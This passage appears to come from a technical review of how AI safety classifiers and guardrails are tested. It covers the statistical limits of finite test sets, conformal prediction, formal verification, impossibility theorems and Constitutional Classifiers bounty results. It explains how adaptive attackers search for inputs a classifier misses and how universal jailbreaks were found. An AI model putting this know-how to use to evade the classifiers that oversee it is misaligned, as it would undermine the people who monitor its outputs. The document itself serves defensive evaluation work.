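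**Harder test sets.** A classifier may score lower on a new dataset because that dataset is harder than the old one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a more ordinary test set and one whose harmless prompts are worded like attacks, because a detector can fail on the second without failing on new data in general. The score of a classifier trained on the new source indicates how hard that source is. JDPI reached 0.990 on WildJailbreak after training on it, but the versions trained on BeaverTailsQA and TomGibbs reached only 0.728 and 0.654 there, so difficulty can't explain those drops. Difficulty explains part of the low scores on BeaverTailsQA, where even the version trained on it reached only 0.877. Nobody trained a guardrail on Young's new prompts, so difficulty remains a possible explanation there.

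A test set can also be less varied than it looks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one published set of attacks all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. A detector could do very well on hundreds of these prompts by recognising that one request.

**Different label rules.** Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", for inputs whose label depends on the policy. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), counting these inputs as safe instead of unsafe raises the 8B model's F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat dataset but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. A change of rule can therefore move the same model's score by about 15 points in either direction. *CourtGuard* gives examples of disputable labels within one dataset, including a "safe" label for a response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for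 diabetes.

Datasets may also label different things. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a label for a prompt's harmfulness can't show whether a jailbreak succeeds. Differences in labelling rules probably explain much of the trouble with BeaverTailsQA and some of Qwen3Guard's drop on Young's prompts. They can't explain why Wang and colleagues' classifiers missed most AdvBench prompts, since those prompts are harmful under almost any policy and the underlying models labelled nearly all of them correctly.

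Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public test prompts, which would inflate their scores on those prompts, but accepts that the data can't prove this and that a difference in style would produce the same pattern. This kind of contamination matters less for the small classifiers, because their developers chose the training data. AdvBench may have been in the pretraining data of the language models that supply the activations, but that would affect cross-validation and held-out-source tests alike.

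The harmless prompts in harmful wording are the best evidence that some classifiers learn a shortcut instead of the right feature, because Wang and colleagues changed the content but kept the form. To address the same risk, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on pairs such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake. The evidence for shortcuts is weaker for Fomin's broader training data, because the drop in performance could equally come from attacks that resemble nothing in the other datasets, which removing features would not fix.

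A developer can tell some of these causes apart before relying on a classifier. Relabelling a sample from the new source under the training policy shows how many of the errors are disagreements about labels, and training a classifier on another part of that source shows how hard the source is to classify. Monitoring the original classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* cites a case in which the AUC of safety classifiers on frozen embeddings fell from 0.85 to chance while their average confidence fell by only 14%.

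## What a finite test set can certify

A safety classifier that catches all 10,000 harmful inputs in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero, because the test may by chance have contained none of the inputs it misses. Statistics can put an upper limit on the miss rate, but only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

### No misses in N inputs

If the miss rate is $p$ and the $N$ harmful test inputs are independent draws, the classifier gets through the test without a miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. With a miss rate of 0.1%, it would get through 10,000 inputs in only about one test in 22,000. The 95% limit is the miss rate at which the chance of a clean test is exactly 5%:

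$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

For $N=10{,}000$ the limit is 0.03%, or up to 300 misses in a million harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formula to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which nobody had the side effect being studied. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. If the test finds misses, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the 3 with 4.7 for one miss, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten.

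The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that a classifier with a miss rate above 0.03% would have less than a 5% chance of completing such a test without a miss. The limit applies only to harmful inputs from the process that supplied the test inputs, labelled by the same rule and scored with the same encoder, stored examples and threshold. It limits the average miss rate over those inputs, so the rate for one kind of harm can be far higher. It doesn't limit false alarms, since a classifier that flags every input would also complete the test without a miss.

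If the test inputs come from a public benchmark, the limit on the miss rate holds for inputs like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared the embeddings of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with those of 9,089 real chatbot queries. The average similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts but 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A test with no misses on one distribution puts no limit on the miss rate for another without some assumption linking the two, such as a cap on their density ratio.

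The limit also assumes that the developer didn't use the test inputs to choose the classifier. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that combine a general-purpose language model with written instructions. One of its methods generates 20 candidate instructions from separate data, then tests them all on the same inputs. For 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, each limit needs 99.75% confidence, which doubles the limit after a clean test from $3/N$ to $6/N$. The paper's prompt-injection experiments aimed for miss rates of at most 10%, 20% or 30%. Every certified guardrail met its target on fresh inputs from the same dataset, but in four of twelve settings this method could not certify any of the 20 candidates.

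### What counts as one observation

Ten thousand inputs provide less information than 10,000 independent observations if many of them are variations on the same request. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of inputs per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With 25 rewordings of each request and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 inputs are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. If the classifier always treats all 25 rewordings alike, the effective sample size is 400, the number of distinct requests, and the limit is 0.75%.

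The choice of unit can change the result even when the data stay the same. In an experiment in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems produced no false detections on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Dividing the same results into 54 finer units lowers the limit to 5.4%, but this is valid only if units from the same component are independent. Published safety results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so the card doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives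 neither the number of trials nor the rounding rule.

For a claim about new sources, each source counts as one observation. Suppose a developer counts a source as passed if the classifier misses less than 5% of its harmful inputs. Fomin's held-out-source test had 17 sources. If one classifier had passed on 17 sources that it had never trained on, the 95% limit on the share of sources where it fails would be

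$$1-0.05^{1/17}\approx 16\%$$

Collecting a million inputs from each source would make the 17 results more precise but leave the 16% limit unchanged. The developer needs 59 sources without a failure to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

Even the 16% limit holds only if the 17 sources are a random sample of the sources the classifier will meet, but some published datasets overlap. A held-out-source test also measures a set of separately trained classifiers, not the one the developer will use. And the limit applies to the share of sources, not the share of inputs, so if the classifier fails on one source in ten, that source could still supply most of the harmful traffic.

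### Kinds of harm missing from the sample

If a kind of harm makes up 0.01% of harmful traffic, 10,000 independent draws contain one example on average, but contain none with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx37\%$. The developer needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the kind makes up 0.001%, even 100,000 draws contain no examples 37% of the time. A developer who can name the kind can test it separately, and if the classifier catches all of 10,000 such requests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for that kind is 0.03%. For kinds that nobody has named, the developer can only estimate how much of the traffic they make up.

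Suppose harmful traffic includes 1,000 rare kinds that make up 0.01% each, or 10% in total. About 368 of them will be missing from a sample of 10,000, and together they account for 3.7% of harmful traffic. The developer can't count the missing kinds but can count those that appear exactly once, and in this example there are also about 368. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the sample size:

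$$\frac{f_1}{N}=\frac{368}{10{,}000}\approx3.7\%$$

Let $p_i$ be the share of traffic that belongs to kind $i$. After $N$ draws, the expected unseen share is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. A kind appears exactly once with probability $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, so the estimate has expected value $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. This is the expected unseen share after $N-1$ draws, which is almost the same as after $N$.

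Individual samples vary more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about $0.61/N$, so a typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a looser guarantee that holds for any distribution. It puts the estimate within 5.1 points of the truth with 95% confidence, so the unseen share in the example could be as high as 8.8%.

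For a similarity-based classifier, the estimate is most useful when applied to the stored harmful examples. If these are a random sample of harmful traffic, it gives the share of later harmful inputs whose kind has no stored example, though the classifier may still catch them. If the classifier has caught all of 10,000 fresh harmful test inputs, the 0.03% limit on its miss rate already accounts for unseen kinds, as long as later harmful traffic has the same distribution.

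The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides harms into kinds. If the developer merges the 1,000 rare kinds into ten broad ones, each appears about 100 times in the sample and the estimate drops to zero, though the classifier's stored examples haven't changed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, saw the reverse with motion-sensor data. When they divided the same recordings into 78 states instead of 14, the share of the data in poorly covered states rose.

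A developer may also want to keep testing until the unseen share looks small enough, but an ordinary confidence limit is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It bounds the chance $R$ that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. For each candidate value $u$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that new kinds of failure turn up less often than $u$. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

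$$1+\lambda(u-Z)$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. While $R$ is at least $u$, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that $R$ has fallen below $u$. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li, Hays and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. They accept that no method based on sampling can limit the expected damage from failures that are extremely rare and extremely costly.

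All of these estimates assume that future traffic will be like the traffic sampled. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues allows testers to draw from a different distribution, but they must know how the two differ. If nobody asked for help with stalking while the developer was collecting data, and 5% of harmful requests next year are about stalking, $f_1/N$ does not account for those requests, because Good–Turing estimates the share of traffic made up of kinds that were already present but happened not to be drawn.

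### Conformal prediction

The limits so far take a classifier's threshold as given. With conformal prediction, the developer chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and the method sets the threshold:

1. Score $N$ harmful inputs that played no part in training.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k$, where $k$ is $\alpha(N+1)$ rounded down.
3. Flag every new input that scores at least that much.

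With 999 harmful inputs and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new harmful input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, and the classifier misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten. The probability of a miss is therefore 1%. This holds for any encoder, but a poor one will need such a low threshold that it flags many harmless inputs.

In its general form, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, called its coverage. A guardrail could abstain when the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless". The probability is an average over both new inputs and the inputs used to set the threshold. In the example, about one in 20 sets of 999 inputs gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 1.6%. Like the $3/N$ limit, coverage is also an average over kinds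 of harm.

The promise requires the old and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but inputs from a new source generally aren't exchangeable with the old ones. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage met its target on new images from the original distribution but fell short on images from a different one. It also fell short when only the mix of classes changed. If the threshold is set from harmful inputs alone, as above, a change in the proportion of harmful inputs doesn't affect coverage of them, but a change in the mix of harms can still lower it. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a guardrail to steer a language model's output and conformal risk control to limit unsafe text, which also requires exchangeability.

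Several extensions replace exchangeability with other assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier one that weights each old input by its density ratio, which is its probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. The developer must know this ratio at least approximately, and the rule that links inputs to labels must stay the same. Like reweighted training, this method can't cover a kind of harm with no old examples.

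Barber and colleagues' own method needs no density ratio, but its guarantee weakens as the distributions move apart. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For independent inputs with equal weights, coverage falls by at most $2d-d^2$. Suppose 5% of later harmful inputs are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged. Then $d=0.05$, and the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 10.75%. The true worst case is about 6%, when the classifier misses every input of the new kind and 1% of the others. The developer has to know the 5% in advance to calculate either figure. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, giving more weight to recent data can reduce the loss, but this helps only once the new kind has started to appear.

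Another approach keeps adjusting the threshold as errors are found. In tests on data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that this restored coverage under severe shift, but made the sets of labels much less informative. A guardrail using this approach would mark many more inputs as possibly harmful. It would also need the true labels of recent inputs, including harmful ones it missed.

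For new sources, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) requires whole groups of data to be exchangeable instead of single inputs. The new source must be like another random draw from the population that supplied the old ones. The method gives each of the $K$ old sources equal weight and reserves a weight of $1/(K+1)$ for the new one. With 17 old sources this is $1/18$, so a developer who asks for a miss rate below 5.6% gets a threshold that flags everything. Sources used to train the encoder don't count towards the 17. The 5.6% is lower than the 16% above because it concerns the average miss rate across new sources, while the 16% is a 95% limit on the share of sources where the classifier fails. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to cases where some data from the new group is already available.

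### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a classifier gives the right answer at every point in a region, without relying on a sample of points. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied it to three guardrail classifiers they had trained, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a text into a vector and applies a linear classifier to it. They defined the harmful region as a box around the vectors of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements.

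A box limits each coordinate to a range, $l_i\le z_i\le u_i$. The score $\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$ rises with $w\cdot z+b$, and each coordinate adds its own term $w_iz_i$ to that sum. The lowest score in the box is therefore at the corner where every term is as small as possible, with $z_i=l_i$ if $w_i$ is positive and $z_i=u_i$ if it is negative:

$$\min_{z\,\in\,\text{box}}(w\cdot z+b)=b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)$$

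If the score at this worst-case point is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box. The check takes one pass through the coordinates, however many points the box contains. Kezins and colleagues first rotated the axes to make the boxes fit tightly. The rotation doesn't change any score.

Kezins and colleagues tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of texts, with two thresholds for each of the three classifiers, and found a counterexample every time. But some of the known harmful texts scored far below the thresholds. The lowest score for the Llama classifier was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. A box that contains a text the classifier misses must contain a counterexample, so for the single large box, scoring the 10,000 texts would have given the same result. Failure was also likely from the start, because the lower of the two thresholds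 was the lowest score among 100 harmful test texts. If those 100 were a random sample from the same source as the 10,000, the chance that none of the 10,000 scores lower is only about 1%.

A counterexample in vector space need not correspond to any text. In the two-dimensional worked example, the known harmful texts were at $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, so the smallest upright box around them runs from 0.8 to 1 across and from 0 to 0.6 up. With $w=(-3,-11)$ and $b=9.5$, the classifier correctly scores the two texts 6.5 and 0.5, but it scores the corner $(1,0.6)$ −0.1. That corner is a counterexample, but it has length 1.17, and the encoder produces only vectors of length 1. All vectors of length 1 inside the box score at least 0.5, so the classifier never misses a real input there. Kezins and colleagues likewise could not turn their counterexamples back into prompts.

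A box that passes the check can also be misleading. With $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, the lowest value in the same box is 1, so the classifier flags every point in the box at a threshold of 0.5. But it misses the new harmful text at $(-0.6,0.8)$, which is outside the box.

The share of harmful inputs a box contains depends on the sample used to draw it. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around 9,900 harmful texts and checked how many of 100 others fell inside. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained 23% of them, and using several boxes raised this to 28% at best. Coverage is low partly because the vectors have so many dimensions. If the axes are fixed in advance, a new vector has at most a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the known range in a given coordinate. But Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and a vector is outside the box if even one is out of range, so up to 83%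 of new vectors can be outside. To find out what share of future harmful inputs a verified box will contain, a developer has to draw a sample, and the limits for finite samples apply again.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted distributions, but the fit can be poor. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful test texts at this threshold, although the fitted distribution implies that it misses 20%. For that model, Kezins and colleagues had to use a simplified distribution that ignores correlations between coordinates. They also point out that kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 texts, such as help with weapons or self-harm,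 have no verified region.

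## Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker's input may come from a familiar source, involve a familiar kind of harm and lie close to the training examples, yet still be new in the sense that the attacker selected it because the classifier misses it. Every guarantee about average performance assumes that inputs arise without regard to the classifier's mistakes, and this adversarial novelty violates that assumption.

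Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 0.03%, the 95% limit after a test of 10,000 harmful inputs without a miss. If an attacker sends 10,000 random harmful requests from the same distribution, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}\approx95\%$$

Even if a classifier misses nothing in a test of $N$ inputs, its true miss rate could still be high enough that $N$ random attempts would probably get at least one harmful input past it. The test therefore offers little reassurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did.

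Attackers can also change a blocked request, look at the result and keep whatever helped. Each try then depends on the earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies. Suppose harmful requests vary in 20 yes-or-no features, and the classifier misses only one of the $2^{20}$ combinations, about one in a million. Trying combinations in random order takes about 500,000 tries on average. If the attacker can see the classifier's score, and each correct feature lowers it, settling the features one at a time takes at most 21 tries. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how hard misses are to find.

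An attacker who finds an input the classifier misses can send it repeatedly, which raises the miss rate on that attacker's traffic to 100%. The density-ratio bound allows for this: an attacker who sends only inputs from the missed 0.03% makes them about 3,300 times as common as before, and 3,300 times 0.03% is about 100%. Conformal prediction also fails, because an input chosen in response to the threshold isn't exchangeable with the inputs used to set it. Formal verification covers every point in the verified region, but an attacker can choose inputs outside it.

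Adaptive testers have repeatedly defeated defences that passed fixed tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, for every system it had tested, the institute found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests. Two theoretical papers argue that every guardrail must have such vulnerabilities.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that every finite set of guardrails fails on some prompt. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement, in a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The proof has three steps:

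1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. Only finitely many computer programs have length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts $x$, it is therefore true that every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$.
2. Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. The program's length is about $\log_2 n$ plus a constant, which is less than $n$ when $n$ is large.
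3. That short program would output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompt evades every guardrail doesn't follow from the proof. The unverifiable statement in the proof is about the length of programs that output the prompt, and a guardrail can enforce a policy without computing that length. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "poison". The theorem applies because the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, yet a one-line program enforces it perfectly.

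Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. Because the number of possible prompts is then finite, a table listing the right decision for each would be a perfect guardrail. Such a table is logically possible but too large to build.

Some policies are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether running it would ever delete a file. A guardrail can still enforce a ban on programs that delete files by blocking every program it can't verify, but it will then block some harmless ones.

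Vassilev's less formal argument is more convincing for safety classifiers. Human language is ambiguous, so people can express the same intent in far more ways than any developer can list. A classifier is therefore likely to miss some harmful inputs, but the argument doesn't establish how frequent these misses are or how hard they are to find. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding them.

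### Filters that are faster than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much faster than the language model it protects cannot always detect harmful prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, for which every such filter has an AUC of practically 0.5 in telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

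The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the key is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can first reduce the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the exponent is 1,024, which reduces to 4 modulo 60, so the key is $2^4=16$. Without the primes, reaching the same answer takes ten squarings.

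A locked message looks like random bits, so it can stand in for the random choices behind a harmless prompt's wording. The model in the theorem has time to open the message and follow it, while the filter does not. The table compares the theorem's premises with a similarity-based guardrail:

| Premise | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| The filter is much faster than the model | Usually, since speed is a main reason to use a small encoder |
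| The filter can't read the model's internal state | Yes for a separate encoder, no for a classifier on the model's own activations |
| Harmless prompts are highly varied | Yes for a chatbot, but not for a tool that accepts a few fixed commands |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Cryptographers commonly assume so |
| The model decodes and follows messages hidden in this way | Only if someone has built or trained it to do so, as far as anyone knows |

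Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. The result matters most to an operator who doesn't trust the model's developer. Generating the harmful prompts for the model in the theorem takes about as little computation as generating harmless ones. The theorem doesn't establish whether such prompts exist for an ordinary model, how common they might be or how much computation it would take to find one.

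Ball and colleagues prove that even filters slower than the model can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker can use. They prove a similar result for filters that read the model's output, but only for harms that are hard to recognise. They note that filtering outputs is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. People label most safety datasets just by reading the texts, so the harms in those datasets are probably easier to recognise than the ones in this theorem.

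### Learning with abstention

A classifier that may abstain can have a guarantee even against an attacker. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove one for the following procedure:

1. The learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled inputs from a distribution $P$.
2. The attacker takes $n$ fresh inputs from $P$ and replaces any number of them with inputs of any kind. The attacker knows $h$, the training data and the learner's code.
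3. The learner receives the whole batch without labels, and decides which inputs to classify with $h$ and which to reject.

Suppose that some classifier in a class of VC dimension $d$ labels every input correctly, including the attacker's. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner misclassifies at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch, whatever the attacker chose, and its rule rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the $n$ original inputs, where

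$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2 2n}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The learner looks for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree, then repeats the search on the rest until no such rival exists. At that point, the remaining inputs that $h$ gets wrong make up at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch. Otherwise the correct classifier, which also agrees with $h$ on the training inputs, would itself be a rival. The procedure never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects other inputs from $P$.

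In the two-dimensional worked example, two linear classifiers agreed on all three training texts but disagreed about the new harmful text at $(-0.6,0.8)$. With a limit of 5% and a batch of 100 inputs, the learner would reject that text if the batch contained six copies of it, but might let it through if there were only five.

The method needs the unlabelled batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely if the rule for rejecting inputs is fixed in advance. Only the batch shows that unusually many inputs fall where the training data doesn't settle the answer. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which extends this work, describes the unlabelled inputs as provably necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the point with a test set containing many copies of handwritten letters that a classifier had got wrong. A simple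 version of their method rejected mostly these copies and stayed accurate on the rest.

A guardrail has to answer each message before the batch is complete, so it can't use the procedure directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check daily, which could reveal an attack, but only after the attacker has received answers. The attacker can also adapt to the new rejection rule, so the learner needs a new batch each time.

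The guarantee is also weak when attacks are rare, because $\varepsilon^*$ is a share of the whole batch. For a linear classifier on a frozen encoder with 768 outputs, $d$ is 769, and an $\varepsilon^*$ of 5% requires about 15 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, they could all succeed without violating this guarantee. Limiting their success to 10% requires an $\varepsilon^*$ of 0.1%, which takes about 56 billion labelled inputs. A developer who accepts more rejections needs fewer. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, keeping errors and rejections below $\varepsilon$ requires a number of inputs that grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, whereas about $d/\varepsilon$ is enough when test inputs come from the training distribution.

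The guarantee limits how often the learner rejects inputs from $P$, but not how often it rejects harmless inputs of a new kind. In general, the share of later inputs that the learner rejects is at most the share it rejects from $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and the distribution of later inputs. If 20% of later inputs are harmless requests on a topic absent from training, the guarantee allows the learner to reject all of them. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same problem with specialists' requests.

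The assumption that some classifier in the class is always right may be the hardest to meet. An attacker can look for harmful texts that the encoder maps to the same points as harmless ones, and no linear classifier on that encoder can label both correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues also study the case where the best classifier has an error rate of $\eta$ on both training and test inputs. In that case, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. When $\eta$ is 1%, $\sqrt\eta$ is 10%.

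### Raising the attacker's cost

A developer who can't rule out misses can still make them hard to find. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, says the aim is to reach a point where finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. In its account of the proof, NIST recommends constantly searching for new harmful prompts, continuously updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

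*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained using a "constitution", a list of written rules that name harmful and harmless categories of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase these texts, generate new attacks to add to the training data, and fine-tune one language model to read inputs and another to read outputs. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

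In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. No submitted attack obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so it was far too strict to use.

An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that on 10,000 generated attacks, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system guarded this way. It withstood 339 participants for five days, but by the end of the seventh, one of them had found a single method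 that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The 4.4% was an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it couldn't show whether such a method existed. Anthropic notes that the participants had an automatic grader to guide them and that the classifiers stayed the same throughout, both of which made the task easier than a real attack.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four designs. An exchange classifier reads the model's answer together with the request. The two-stage design uses a cheap classifier to decide which exchanges a more expensive one should read. In the production design, the cheap classifier is linear and uses the guarded model's own activations. A "high-risk" vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

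| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the production design, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But their version of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new designs.

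The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain than the fall in cost. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although attackers learn from one attempt to the next. The designs also guarded different models, and the result depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme found no method that got every question answered under the two-stage design, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

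The production design is relevant to classifiers that compare embeddings with stored examples, although its own classifiers don't do this. The more compute-intensive classifier runs only on exchanges that the linear one has flagged, about 5.5% of ordinary traffic, so an attack that the linear classifier scores as harmless gets past both. Attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability, which is some evidence that a linear classifier can withstand directed search when it uses a strong model's activations, is trained on varied attacks and has a low threshold. The evidence covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the guarded model's own refusals may have stopped some attempts. The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't apply to the linear classifier, because the classifier uses the guarded model's internal state.

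With a nearest-neighbour classifier, a developer can respond to each discovered attack immediately by storing it as an example. But a stored example affects only the inputs nearest to it, so an attacker may need to change the attack only slightly to evade the update.

AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart and found that the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. Many attackers could still obtain a day of expert work, and automated tools can reduce the human time needed. The defence also depends on the developer finding and fixing a jailbreak before the attacker has used it enough to justify the search.
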